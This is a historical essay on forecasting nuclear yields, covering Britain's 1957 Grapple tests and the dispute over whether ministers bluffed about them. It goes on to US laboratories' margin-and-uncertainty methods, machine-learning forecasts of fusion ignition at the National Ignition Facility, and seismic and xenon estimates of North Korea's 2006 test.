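The first report from the Pacific put Short Granite's yield at 0.5 Mt. On 16 May, the day after the test, Macmillan congratulated Penney on the "first megaton weapon test". On 17 May Aubrey Jones, the minister of supply, told the press that the preliminary results were "in the megaton range". By 20 May officials in London had learned that the yield was closer to 0.3 Mt. In a note found by Chapman, Jones told Macmillan the next day that there could be "no question of our going back in public" on the statement.

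Macmillan spoke to the House of Commons that same day, and Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, shows that he chose his words carefully. He called the test successful "both operationally and scientifically" but said that national security prevented him from giving the precise yield. He did not repeat the word "megaton". When a Labour member said that Macmillan now knew the bomb worked, he replied that this summed up the result "rather too cursorily". This was a fair hint, but few listeners can have understood it, because he went on to talk about the work needed to turn a test device into a weapon.

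Another member said the American press widely believed Britain was far ahead of both Russia and America. Macmillan did not dispute this. He ended by saying that the tests had put Britain in a better position in the disarmament talks.

The government invited journalists to watch the second test, Orange Herald, from a ship. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, a 1992 London Review of Books article by Norman Dombey and Eric Grove, discusses the resulting stories. The *Manchester Guardian* ran the headline "Britain Carries Out Second H-Test" and said that the explosion was even bigger than the first. The explosion was larger, but the device was not a hydrogen bomb. To meet their weekend deadlines, the reporters had written their accounts before the explosion, with help from an officer who had seen the first test.

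According to Norris, only William Connor of the *Daily Mirror* waited to see the explosion before writing about it. He still put its power at five million tons of TNT, about seven times the true yield.

After Purple Granite, the weakest of the three tests, the newspaper for the troops on Christmas Island announced a "hat trick". The Ministry of Supply said the tests had been "so successful that nothing could be gained from continuing them". Five weeks later Macmillan told a committee of ministers that Britain would need more tests.

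The journalist Chapman Pincher, who had watched Orange Herald, learned privately after returning to London that all three tests had been "something of a flop". In a 1979 book he wrote that the government had kept this secret because it would have to repeat the tests and feared that Labour would exploit the failure.

### The charge of a bluff

Dombey and Grove argued in 1992 that the tests had been a "thermonuclear bluff" and that none of the four devices Britain tested in 1957 was a true hydrogen bomb. They thought Orange Herald and Grapple X were large fission bombs and the two Granites were fission bombs boosted with fusion fuel. Ministers had called the tests thermonuclear and put them "in the megaton range" largely to impress the United States. The bluff worked, and within four years of deciding to build a hydrogen bomb, Britain had its special nuclear relationship with Washington.

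The government had still not published any of the yields, so Dombey and Grove had to rely on scattered evidence. An obituary of Cook, co-written by Penney, revealed that one of the Grapple tests had used a fallback fission bomb. A declassified American report said that Britain had shown the Americans two boosted fission designs. Herbert York of Livermore, who had observed Short Granite, told them he had estimated its yield at less than half a megaton from the apparent size of the fireball.

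Dombey and Grove also interviewed several people who remembered the program, or read their accounts. The most important was John Ward, a distinguished theoretical physicist who spent six months at Aldermaston in 1955 and said he had worked out the two-stage principle there by himself. They gave Ward most of the credit for Britain's eventual success. Their case relies heavily on Ward's recollections, and he had left Aldermaston on bad terms with Penney.

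The official yields, released the following year, showed that they had been right that all three Malden Island tests yielded less than a megaton and that Orange Herald was the fallback. York's estimate for Short Granite was also correct.

Dombey and Grove were wrong about the other devices. The Granites had two stages, even though the second performed badly. Grapple X was a successful hydrogen bomb, but in a letter published in December 1992 they took it for a fission bomb of 100 to 200 kt. That was too low by a factor of 9 to 18, a larger error than any the designers made. They had reasoned backward from the belief that Britain first tested a two-stage bomb in April 1958.

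Norris had made a similar mistake a few months earlier. He estimated the British yield by taking American figures for the total yield of all countries' tests in 1957 and 1958, subtracting the American share, and making some further assumptions. His estimate for the seven largest Grapple tests was 8.5 Mt, and the yields Maclellan lists add up to 7.6 Mt. But Norris assigned only 1 Mt of his total to the four tests of 1957, which released about 3 Mt. He too doubted that any of the four had been a two-stage bomb.

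### The replies

John Baylis, a historian of British nuclear strategy, answered the bluff theory in a 1994 academic article, which Cathcart summarized for newspaper readers. Baylis argued that Dombey and Grove had ignored how closely British and American scientists were already cooperating. American experts had attended the tests and estimated the yields themselves, so false British statements could not have fooled them. He thought the Americans were impressed by the progress they saw.

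Arnold and Pyne's history, in a passage that Maclellan quotes, calls the first tests valuable but "undeniably disappointing as the American observers too were well aware".

Chapman argues in reply that the government's megaton claim began as a premature celebration of an unconfirmed result, not as a planned deception. The dates partly support him. But the first report of 0.5 Mt was already well short of a megaton, so Jones was exaggerating on 17 May even if he believed that figure. After 20 May, ministers knew that the yield was lower still and decided not to correct the statement.

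Under pressure from an Australian royal commission in the 1980s, the British government said that "in the megaton range" meant anything from a few hundred kilotons to several megatons. By that definition, the phrase was accurate even for Short Granite. But if ministers had understood it that way in 1957, the correction from 0.5 to 0.3 Mt would have made no difference, and Jones would have had no reason to discuss going back on the claim.

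Some of the government's other statements were incomplete rather than false. Macmillan could call Short Granite a success because the aircraft had dropped it accurately, the secondary had partly worked, and the scientists had learned something. In his memoirs he called it "the successful explosion of the first British H-bomb". It was technically a hydrogen bomb, but he left out how weak it was. The government's silence about Orange Herald was more misleading, because it let journalists describe a fission bomb as a hydrogen bomb.

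The claim that nothing could be gained from more tests was false. Cook had told Oulton the opposite on the evening of the third test.

Less than a year before it overstated a yield to hide a disappointing result, the government had understated another to hide a broken promise. In June 1956 Britain tested a boosted fission bomb off Western Australia. Eden had assured the Australian prime minister that it would be no more than two and a half times as powerful as Britain's first bomb, which had yielded 25 kt. The official yield was 60 kt, just inside that limit. In the 1980s it emerged that the true figure was 98 kt, although some later books, including Maclellan's, still give 60.

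Baylis defends Macmillan's exaggerations by arguing that deterrence is partly psychological. That is a reason to mislead an enemy, but the people most thoroughly misled were British voters and members of Parliament, who were debating whether the tests should continue.

### What Washington and Moscow knew

The Americans had good information from the start. York saw the first explosion himself, the US Air Force had a monitoring team on Penrhyn Island, south of the test site, and American scientists helped analyze samples from the radioactive cloud. It is hard to believe that anyone in Washington with access to their reports thought Britain had exploded a megaton bomb in May 1957.

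Dombey and Grove's own account weakens their case on this point. They describe a meeting in Albuquerque, soon after Macmillan visited President Eisenhower in October 1957, at which the British explained their designs and the Americans were supposed only to listen. The British first described the fission and boosted designs they had tested, and the Americans were "polite but not too interested" until the British showed them a two-stage design. If this is right, then months before Congress changed the law, Britain told American weapons scientists what it had really tested.

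Bradbury, of Los Alamos, recalled that the British kept hinting that they had something beyond an ordinary fission bomb, so he asked them for its weight, size and shape, "just what you could see" from the outside. From their answer he realized that they had reinvented the idea behind Ivy Mike, and he hastily called a recess. Norris, who quotes the recollection, is unsure when the meeting took place, but suggests it was possibly in December 1957. Britain had already tested the Granites, so Dombey and Grove can't be right that the two-stage design was untested.

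The bluff might still have worked on politicians who did not see the scientists' reports. Dombey and Grove list three things that helped Macmillan persuade Eisenhower: the apparent success of the tests, the improvement in relations after the Suez crisis, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Sputnik was probably much more important than the tests. Within three weeks of its launch, Eisenhower and Macmillan agreed to work toward closer cooperation, before Britain had exploded a bomb of more than a megaton.

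The new law that Eisenhower signed on 2 July 1958 gave special treatment to allies that had made substantial progress in nuclear weapons. Britain no longer needed to bluff by then, because Grapple X and Grapple Y had demonstrated its progress.

Much less is known about the Soviet side. Cathcart says only that the British public "and, perhaps, the Russians" were duped. The Soviet Union had no observers at Malden Island, so its scientists would have had to rely on distant measurements and any debris they could collect. No Soviet estimate of the yields seems to be public. Spies might also have helped Moscow, though none of the main accounts of the dispute offers evidence of this.

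Macmillan's later remarks have added to the confusion. On 29 April 1958, the day after Grapple Y, he told Parliament, this time correctly, that the test was "in the megaton range". Hansard (1958) records Gaitskell's reply that Britain already had the bomb and so did not need more tests. Macmillan answered that Gaitskell would have spoken more responsibly if he had accepted an invitation to discuss the matter "a little more intimately".

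Dombey and Grove take this to mean that Macmillan would have told Gaitskell privately that Britain did not yet have a megaton hydrogen bomb. But Grapple X had yielded 1.8 Mt five months earlier, so Macmillan more likely meant that Britain had no such bomb ready for service, or that the design needed further work.

### Comparing designs in 1958

The two governments signed an agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after the law changed, and it came into force on 4 August. Their weapons scientists met in Washington later that month. The Americans described nine of their weapons, three of them hydrogen bombs, and the British described the weapons they were developing. The US Atomic Energy Commission reported afterward that Britain had reached "an advanced state of weapon research and development" in both fission and fusion. It expected some British advances to be useful to the United States.

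Macmillan was delighted. He wrote in his diary on 1 September that Britain was in some respects as advanced as the Americans, or more so, and that the Americans had expected to do all the giving.

A second meeting, in Albuquerque from 15 to 17 September, produced a more exact comparison. The Americans judged that Britain's tests of two-stage devices matched what they themselves had known in about 1954 or 1955. On one type of design, which censors have removed from the published report, they rated British knowledge as equal to or somewhat better than their own in 1956. Britain was therefore two to four years behind overall, which fits the interval of less than four years between Bravo and Grapple X. The Americans also noticed that the British had made no major effort to ensure that an accident could not set off a nuclear explosion.

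This assessment is the best evidence of what Grapple had achieved. The Americans needed to judge the British designs accurately to decide what was worth exchanging, and they could compare them with designs they had tested themselves. They found that Britain had a real hydrogen bomb program, not the bluff that Dombey and Grove later described, but that it was less advanced than their own, contrary to what the British press had suggested in 1957.

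At the same meeting the United States gave Britain blueprints and material specifications for several American warheads. According to Dombey and Grove, Britain's first operational two-stage bomb, which entered service in 1961, was a version of one of these warheads. Baylis thinks an all-British design later replaced it. The details are still hard to check. Spivey lists a paper by Richard Moore on the first British two-stage warheads, but it appeared in Los Alamos's restricted journal.

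Dombey returned to the subject in 2021 with *Neither British nor Independent and No Deterrent* in the London Review of Books. He describes the warhead on Britain's Trident missiles as essentially a copy of an American one and says Britain gave up designing its own long ago.

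## How weapons laboratories learned to state their own uncertainty

British designers got better at forecasting the yields of their hydrogen bombs by testing them, and American designers did the same, with many more tests. In 2004 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, tried to judge how reliable the American predictions were. In *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) proposed counting the tests that "confounded the experts", either by missing the expected yield or by giving a nuclear yield when nobody expected one. They guessed that about 24 of nearly 1,200 tests, or 2 percent, had done so.

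The guess came from informal talks with laboratory staff, and Eardley and colleagues suggested that an outside historian do a proper count. The guess may well be low, since about a dozen such surprises, from Trinity to the cold test of the W80 warhead, are already public even though most forecasts are still secret. But most of the public cases date from before 1965, so the rate probably fell as designers gained experience.

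A crude count of past failures can predict risk better than experts' calculations. NASA once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in 100,000, but the actual rate was one or two in 100. Eardley and colleagues point out that the failure rate of earlier space launches, perhaps 10 percent, would have overstated the risk but come much closer.

### What testing and rivalry could teach

Designers learned more from tests about whether a forecast was wrong than about why. According to Eardley and colleagues, the instruments in underground tests mostly recorded totals, such as the yields of the primary and the secondary. Designers also rarely fired the same device several times, so they could not easily tell a mistake in their calculations from random variation between devices.

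Weapons designers dealt with gaps in their understanding of the physics by adjusting their computer codes to match past tests. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a 2009 review that Congress requested, describes four adjustable "knobs", numbers that stand in for processes physicists do not understand in detail. The committee said that together the knobs represent the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion.

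Competition between Los Alamos and Livermore offered another check. A second team with its own codes may notice an error that the first team has stopped looking for, and each laboratory had a motive to find fault with the other. The reviews are mostly secret, so it is hard to say how many mistakes this competition prevented. It did not prevent the failure of Livermore's Koon device or of Los Alamos's W52 warhead.

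The laboratories cooperated unevenly even after testing ended. Eardley and colleagues describe a government review in 2003 and 2004 that concluded the laboratories were not working together on their new method of assessing weapons and that the designers were too isolated from outside science. Some laboratory managers called parts of the review misinformed. In 2009 the National Research Council still wanted more peer review before the laboratories certified any new warhead without a test, but it thought they should keep exploring different ways of estimating uncertainty.

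### Margins and uncertainties

The last American nuclear test took place in September 1992. The laboratory directors must still write to the Secretary of Energy every year about whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether testing needs to resume. In 2001, according to the National Research Council, the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU, to support these judgments.

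In QMU, analysts divide an explosion into stages and assess whether each stage will do enough to start the next. Eardley and colleagues compare this to a car engine, in which a spark that is too weak will not ignite the fuel, but any spark above a certain strength will burn nearly all of it. They call such a stage a gate, and the steep drop near the threshold a cliff. The best-known cliff in a hydrogen bomb is the point at which the primary becomes too weak to ignite the secondary.

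Physicists usually estimate the error in a result by multiplying the uncertainty in each input by how strongly the result depends on it, then combining the products. This method assumes that the result changes smoothly, so it fails near a cliff, where a small change in the primary can eliminate most of the yield. Quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) instead measures how far away the cliff is.

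In the National Research Council's version, the margin *M* is the distance between the best estimate of what a stage delivers, *V*, and the best estimate of what the next stage needs, *T*. For *V*, designers use the low end of the normal operating range. The uncertainty *U* adds the possible errors in the two estimates:

*M* = *V* − *T*

*U* = (how much lower *V* might really be) + (how much higher *T* might really be)

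Suppose a secondary needs 60 units of energy from the primary, and the primary should deliver at least 100. Each estimate could be off by 10 units. The margin is 40, the uncertainty is 20, and *M*/*U* is 2. If both errors reduce the margin, the primary still delivers 90 units when the secondary needs 70. The table compares this warhead with an older one whose primary has weakened to 80 units. The numbers are invented, and the last two rows assume the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

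| | New warhead | Aged warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Margin *M* | 40 | 20 |
| Uncertainty *U* | 20 | 20 |
| *M*/*U* | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of failure if "10 units" means one standard deviation | 0.2% | 8% |
| Chance of failure if "10 units" means two standard deviations | Negligible | 0.2% |

The ratio therefore means little unless designers also say how they defined *U*. In 2009 the National Research Council found no agreement at the laboratories on whether *U* meant one standard deviation or two. Definitions of the margin also differ. Eardley and colleagues subtract *U* before they calculate *M*, which would give the new warhead in the example a ratio of 1 instead of 2.

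QMU has still been useful for deciding what to fix. The laboratories showed Eardley and colleagues ratios of 2 to 10 for most of the possible failures they had studied. The designers changed one component that had an unsatisfactory ratio, although the change slightly reduced the ratio for another part. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), an audit for Congress, called the method highly promising but still in the early stages of development.

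### What U leaves out

A stated uncertainty can include only the errors that someone has thought to estimate. The National Research Council found that the laboratories had mostly varied the inputs to their codes, such as the properties of materials, and recorded how much the results changed. That method misses errors in the code itself. The committee listed some physical processes that the codes treated crudely or left out, and it warned that there might be important others that nobody had recognized.

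Comparing a code with past experiments reveals some of these errors. But the committee saw no clear way to estimate how accurate a code would be for an experiment not yet done. Designers have to judge whether a new device is close enough to tested ones for the codes to be about as accurate as before. The committee thought a new warhead could in principle be certified without a test if it was sufficiently "close" to tested designs, and it asked the laboratories to find ways to measure closeness.

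The committee also distinguished between random differences among devices and gaps in knowledge that affect all of them. If 10 percent of warheads have a random defect, firing two at a target raises the chance that at least one works from 90 to 99 percent. If there is instead a 10 percent chance that the designers have misunderstood the physics and every warhead will fail, the chance stays at 90 percent when two are fired. The errors in the forecasts for Bravo, Romeo and Union probably came from a shared gap in knowledge.

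Eardley and colleagues accepted that designers might have missed a way for a weapon to fail, but argued that this should not hold up the method. They thought people could cite "unknown unknowns" to object to anything short of new nuclear tests. They also thought designers now understood nearly everything about how the weapons work, at least qualitatively.

That argument is fairly strong for the weapons in service, which the laboratories had tested and were trying to change as little as possible. It is much weaker for a new kind of device, where a qualitative understanding may not be enough to predict the yield. The designers of Bravo understood qualitatively how their device worked but still underestimated its yield.

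### The laser that was supposed to ignite by 2012

Since 1992, the best public test of the laboratories' forecasting has been an attempt to produce fusion with a laser. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF), 192 laser beams heat the inside of a metal can the size of a pencil eraser. The can gives off X-rays, which compress a capsule of deuterium and tritium about the size of a small pea. The physics resembles that of a bomb's secondary, and the work involves many of the same institutions and methods, but the yields are public. Ignition usually means that the fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers.

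Early forecasts of the laser energy needed were far too low. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Livermore's director, Kim Budil, recalls that John Nuckolls, who proposed the idea in the 1960s, thought it would take about 1,000 joules. It eventually took about 2 million. Nuckolls had only a pencil and a simple computer model that treated the implosion as perfectly round.

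Later forecasters had better tools. In 2005 Eardley and colleagues expected that by 2010 the National Ignition Facility (NIF) would be trying to achieve ignition. The laboratories later moved the target date to the end of September 2012, when a dedicated campaign of experiments ended without ignition.

*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a later analysis of a shot from March 2012. A simulation of a flawless implosion gave 33 quadrillion neutrons (3.3 × 10¹⁶), while the real shot gave 0.42 quadrillion, about an eightieth as many. The real shot released about 1.2 kilojoules of fusion energy, less than a thousandth of what ignition required.

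The biggest single cause of the lost yield was the "tent", a very thin membrane that held the capsule in place. In the simulations, it left a defect that pushed cold fuel into the hot center, which by itself cut the yield by a factor of 15. Uneven X-rays alone cut it by a factor of 8, and roughness on the capsule's surface by a factor of 5. A three-dimensional simulation that included all the flaws gave a yield only 1.4 times the measured one.

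The designers knew the tent was there but underestimated its effect. They had powerful computers, decades of experience and plenty of outside reviewers, yet their prediction was off by far more than the Bravo designers' was. They could find the cause more easily, though, because they could change one thing and fire again within months.

### A surprise in 2021 and a forecast in 2022

Over the next nine years NIF's scientists changed the laser pulse, replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones, and made the capsules larger. On 8 August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules (MJ), about 70 percent of the laser's energy. R&D World reported that this was eight times the yield of experiments that spring and 25 times the record from 2018.

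The team then tried to repeat the shot and got much lower yields. The design was close to the point where yield drops steeply, so small defects in a capsule or small errors in the laser pulse greatly reduced the yield. Although the repeats were disappointing as attempts at ignition, they were very useful for forecasting because they showed how much the yield of a single design could vary.

A Livermore group used them to build a new forecasting model. Kustowski and colleagues describe how it worked:

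1. The group ran about 30,000 simulations of the 2021 design with different flaws, such as a lopsided implosion or a badly timed shock. It trained a neural network to imitate the simulations, because the next step needed about a million runs.
2. For the August shot and each repeat, it worked out which combinations of flaws would explain the measurements.
3. It combined the answers into one estimate of how often flaws of each size occur at NIF.
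4. It ran a few dozen simulations of the new design and used them to adapt the neural network. It then applied the same range of flaws to the new design, which gave a probability for each possible yield.

The new design used a slightly thicker capsule and raised the laser's energy from 1.9 to 2.05 MJ. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*, the group showed its forecast to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. The forecast gave a 50.2 percent chance of ignition, compared with 17.3 percent for the 2021 design. On 5 December 2022 the shot released 3.15 MJ, and NIF achieved ignition for the first time.

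The published probability of ignition has since changed. In 2023, Kustowski and colleagues put it at 48 percent, and at 7 percent for the 2021 design. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) put it at more than 70 percent and said the prediction came before the experiment. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives the exact figure as 74 percent, but also reports that later changes to the model's physics had raised the estimate from 50 to 70 percent.

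The forecast before the shot was almost certainly close to 50 percent. The laboratory's own account supports this, and Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, the abstract of a talk on the work, gives a probability of around 50 percent a week before the shot. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* reports that Livermore's director said in December 2022 that the odds had been better than 50 percent. The 74 percent figure seems to come from a model that the group improved after it knew the result, so it is weaker evidence that the group could predict the outcome.

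A forecast of 50 percent can't be far wrong whatever happens, and one success does little to confirm it. Kelli Humbird, a member of the group, made the same point at the time. The yield forecast is more informative. The group gave a 50.2 percent chance of exceeding 2.05 MJ, so its median forecast was almost exactly 2.05 MJ, and the actual yield was about 1.5 times as high. That is very good for an experiment in which small changes in conditions can greatly alter the yield. The laboratory also reported a projected yield of two to three times the 2021 record, or about 2.7 to 4 MJ, which is probably what the group expected if the capsule ignited.

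### The record since then

Kustowski and colleagues reported in November 2023 that later shots with the same laser energy had agreed with the model. They also published forecasts for three untested designs, with chances of ignition between 74 and 93 percent. For one design, the middle half of the forecast yields ran from 2.8 to 7.3 MJ. NIF's results do vary that much. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that a design that had given 5 MJ released 8.6 MJ, more than four times the laser's energy, when the team fired it again on 7 April 2025 with a better capsule and laser delivery.

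In June 2025 a team led by Los Alamos achieved ignition at NIF with its own target, which had windows in the can to let X-rays out for other experiments. The yield was 2.4 MJ (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach*, 2025). In March 2026 the record yield was still 8.6 MJ (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). By then damage to the optics had forced NIF to limit the laser's energy temporarily (Brunton, *National Ignition Facility Update*, 2026).

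The next hard test will come from an upgrade to raise the laser's energy. NNSA (2026), the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, approved a path forward for the upgrade in April. Kustowski and colleagues' simulations suggest that yields may level off after it. That forecast is harder to make than the one in 2022 because it concerns energies that NIF has never reached.

### Would these methods have caught Bravo's error?

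Forecasts at NIF improved mainly because the scientists fired similar designs many times, measured how far each result fell below the simulation, and assumed that the next shot would have the same kinds of flaws. Faster computers made this practical, but the computers of 2012 had not been enough without the data. Stating a probability also helped, because it showed the laboratory's leaders that failure was as likely as success. Rival laboratories probably improved each other's forecasts too, but the evidence for this is weaker.

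Probably none of this would have caught the error in the Bravo forecast before the test, because the designers had no earlier full-scale shot with solid fuel to check their calculations against. QMU might not have revealed a problem either, since laboratories use it mainly to check that a weapon will yield enough, and Bravo would have passed easily. Eardley and colleagues say that designers should consider deviations upward as well as downward. But to get a large enough *U*, the designers would have had to suspect whichever part of the calculation was wrong, and seventy years later nobody is sure which part that was. A formal method might not have improved on the upper limit of about 15 Mt that the designers had already given the task force by judgment alone.

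The modern methods would have been more useful for the tests that followed. After Bravo, the designers doubled their forecast for Romeo, but it was still too low. A group using Livermore's 2022 approach would have listed the mistakes that could explain Bravo's yield, applied each to Romeo, and given the task force a range of yields that might well have included the actual one.

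## How outsiders estimate a yield: North Korea's 2006 test

A government that explodes a bomb under its own territory can measure the yield from close by and keep the result secret, so other countries have to estimate it from far away, as they did after North Korea's first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Outsiders rarely learn a foreign program's forecast, but North Korea reportedly told China to expect about 4 kt. Most estimates of the actual yield are below 1 kt.

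### The explosion under Mount Mantap

Outsiders know the forecast yield only second-hand. *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program* (Hecker 2006) describes a visit to Pyongyang about three weeks after the test. North Korean officials told Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, that they had given the Chinese and Russian embassies two hours' notice. They gave no clear answer when he asked whether the notice included a yield. Chinese officials told him it included the time, the place and a yield of about 4 kt.

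*North Korean nuclear test* (Kim and Richards, 2007) places the explosion very close to Mount Mantap, a 2,205-meter peak in the northeast where satellite images had shown tunneling since the late 1990s. The location came from recordings at 31 seismic stations worldwide, but the signal was so weak that the US Geological Survey's automatic system missed it. *Seismic Source and Path Calibration in the Korean Peninsula* (Herrmann, Walter and Pasyanos) reports that analysts found the waves once they knew where to look.

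The published magnitudes differed. Garwin and von Hippel, in *A Technical Analysis*, report that the US Geological Survey gave 4.2, while South Korea's state geology center gave 3.58 to 3.7 and a yield of 0.55 kt. Chinese specialists told Hecker that their nearby stations had recorded 4.1 to 4.2, from which they estimated a yield close to 1 kt. The International Data Centre in Vienna, which processes recordings for the treaty banning nuclear tests, gave 4.1. Russia's defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, gave a much higher yield of 5 to 15 kt, according to Physics Today.

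The American government took a week to comment on the yield. On 16 October the *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* (2006) reported that air samples collected on 11 October contained radioactive debris, which confirmed a nuclear explosion. It put the yield at "less than a kiloton" and gave no other details.

### Explosion or earthquake?

Seismologists first have to establish that a signal came from an explosion. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, which produces strong shear waves, or S waves, that shake the ground sideways. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so it mostly produces P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path. P waves travel faster and arrive first, so seismologists can compare the two kinds of wave on a single recording. A high ratio of P to S suggests an explosion.

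The comparison works best at high frequencies and at stations within about 2,000 km. *Exploitation of the IMS and Other Data for a Comprehensive Advanced Analysis* (Murphy, Kohl and colleagues, 2010), a study for the US State Department, found that the comparison unambiguously identified the 2006 test and a second one in 2009 as explosions. *Seismic signature* (Richards and Kim, 2007) compared recordings of the 2006 test from a Chinese station about 370 km away with those of earthquakes and chemical explosions in the same region. The test's P wave began very abruptly, as expected from an explosion. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) reports that the same ratio later helped to separate North Korea's tests from the small earthquakes they set off.

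An older method compares the strength of surface waves, the slow waves that travel along the ground, with that of P waves. Explosions usually produce relatively weak surface waves, but both North Korean tests produced unusually strong ones, so Murphy and colleagues called the comparison inconclusive. They could not fully explain the waves' strength.

None of these methods can distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Garwin and von Hippel calculate that 500 tons of a common mining explosive would fit into the last 60 meters of a tunnel about 3 meters high and wide. Mines use charges that large, but the blasts rarely produce such strong signals. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, found that industrial blasts typically register 1.5 to 2 magnitude units below what the same charge could produce, partly because miners fire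 it in stages. An ordinary mining blast was therefore unlikely, but a deliberate hoax remained possible until someone found radioactive debris.

### From magnitude to yield

The next step is to measure the body-wave magnitude, m_b, from the P waves that reach distant stations:

m_b = log₁₀(*A* / *T*) + correction for distance and depth

Here *A* is how far the ground moves and *T* is the time each vibration takes. An increase of one unit of magnitude means ten times as much movement. Seismologists average the results from many stations, because local rock can strengthen or weaken the signal at any one of them. The International Data Centre's figure of 4.1 came from 16 stations, the nearest more than 3,500 km away.

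They then convert the magnitude into a yield *Y*, in kilotons:

m_b = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*Y*)

The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) explains where the two constants come from. Seismologists plot the magnitudes of explosions with known yields and fit a line, usually straight. In 2006 no such explosion had taken place at the North Korean site, so seismologists had to borrow constants from elsewhere.

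Khalturin and colleagues give *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75 for the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, and say that the same values should apply to other regions of old, stable rock. Garwin and von Hippel used them for North Korea. With a magnitude of 4.1, the calculation is:

log₁₀(*Y*) = (4.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −0.47

*Y* = 0.34 kt

The constant *a* is smaller where P waves lose more energy travelling through the Earth, as they do in the hot rock beneath Nevada. American analysts had to allow for this difference when they estimated the yields of Soviet tests. The table shows how much it matters. The first, third and fourth formulas come from Khalturin and colleagues, and the second is for a hypothetical site with the same slope as Kazakhstan but weaker signals.

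| Conditions | *a* | *b* | Yield if m_b is 4.1 | m_b expected from 4 kt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, stable rock (Kazakhstan) | 4.45 | 0.75 | 0.34 kt | 4.9 |
| Hypothetical site with weaker signals | 4.05 | 0.75 | 1.2 kt | 4.5 |
| Nevada, below the water table | 3.92 | 0.81 | 1.7 kt | 4.4 |
| Upper limit for signals from hard rock | 4.64 | 0.73 | 0.18 kt | 5.1 |

A magnitude of 4.1 could therefore mean anything from about 0.2 to 1.7 kt, but the last column gives good evidence that the test fell short of 4 kt. A 4 kt explosion should have moved the ground about six times as much as the test did in stable rock, and twice as much even in Nevada. The constant *a* would have to be about 3.65 for 4 kt to register as only 4.1, which is very unlikely under Mount Mantap because it stands on some of the oldest and most stable rock in the region. North Korea could also have muffled the explosion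 in a large cavity, but it had no obvious reason to do so after announcing the test.

Errors in the magnitude also matter. Because *b* is less than 1, an error of 0.1 changes the yield by more than a third, and Garwin and von Hippel note that an error of 0.5 changes it by a factor of about 4.6. The formula works only for the kind of magnitude it was built for. South Korea's magnitudes of 3.58 to 3.7 would give 0.07 to 0.1 kt, far below the 0.55 kt the country announced. Its scientists presumably used a local magnitude scale with its own conversion, which would explain why the agencies disagreed more about magnitude than about yield.

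Two American seismologists gave Garwin and von Hippel their estimates within a week of the test. Terry Wallace of Los Alamos thought the yield was between 0.5 and 2 kt and was 90 percent confident that it was below 1 kt. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University estimated 0.4 kt, with a 68 percent chance that the yield was between 0.2 and 0.7 kt and a 95 percent chance that it was below 1 kt. An explosion of 5 kt, Ivanov's lowest figure, would have produced a magnitude of about 5.0 in stable rock or 4.5 in Nevada, and no agency measured either.

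### The effect of depth

The simple formula assumes that the testers buried the bomb at a normal depth for its yield. Murphy and colleagues give a rule of thumb for that depth, about 130 meters times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. A deeper explosion produces a weaker signal because the weight of the rock above confines it more tightly. Herrmann and colleagues point out that if North Korea's designers had expected a larger yield and dug the tunnel for it, the bomb was too deep for the energy it released. Analysts who assumed a normal depth would then underestimate the yield.

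Murphy and colleagues tried to measure the effect on the 2009 test by comparing the P waves at distant stations with a theoretical model of an explosion. A 2.0 kt explosion at 100 meters fitted about as well as a 4.8 kt explosion at 800 meters, so depth alone made the yield uncertain by a factor of 2.4.

To narrow this down, they compared the 2006 and 2009 tests. The explosions were only about 2.5 km apart, so their waves took almost the same route to each station. Dividing one recording's strength at each frequency by the other's cancels the effect of the route and leaves only the differences between the explosions. No single depth for both explosions between 100 and 800 meters could explain the result. The best fit was 0.9 kt at about 200 meters in 2006 and 4.6 kt at about 550 meters in 2009. The evidence at the highest frequencies, which are especially useful for judging depth, came mainly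 from one station in South Korea.

This estimate of 0.9 kt is probably the most careful of the early ones, and it is more than twice what the simple formula gives with stable-rock constants. If it is right, the forecast for the 2006 test was still about 4.4 times the actual yield, or about 12 times if the yield was instead 0.34 kt.

The 2009 test also shows how badly a borrowed formula can fail. Murphy and colleagues calculated a yield of about 32 kt from its surface waves and about 0.1 kt from another type of regional wave. They rejected both estimates because the surface waves were abnormally strong and the regional measurement gave the 2006 and 2009 tests the same magnitude, although the second was clearly much larger.

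### What the xenon proved

Fission produces radioactive xenon, a gas that does not react with rock or wash out of the air in rain. It can seep to the surface through cracks even when a tunnel traps almost everything else. Garwin and von Hippel estimate that a 1 kt explosion splits about 60 grams of plutonium and makes roughly 2 grams each of xenon-133 and xenon-135.

Detectors can pick up about 1,000 atoms of xenon-133 or 100 of xenon-135 in a cubic meter of air. Martin Kalinowski, an expert on radioactive xenon, calculated for Garwin and von Hippel that the first gas to escape would have zigzagged about 1,000 km over the Sea of Japan in three days. If the ground had leaked 0.1 percent of the remaining xenon each day, the cloud would still have held 100 times the detectable amount of xenon-133 and 10 times that of xenon-135.

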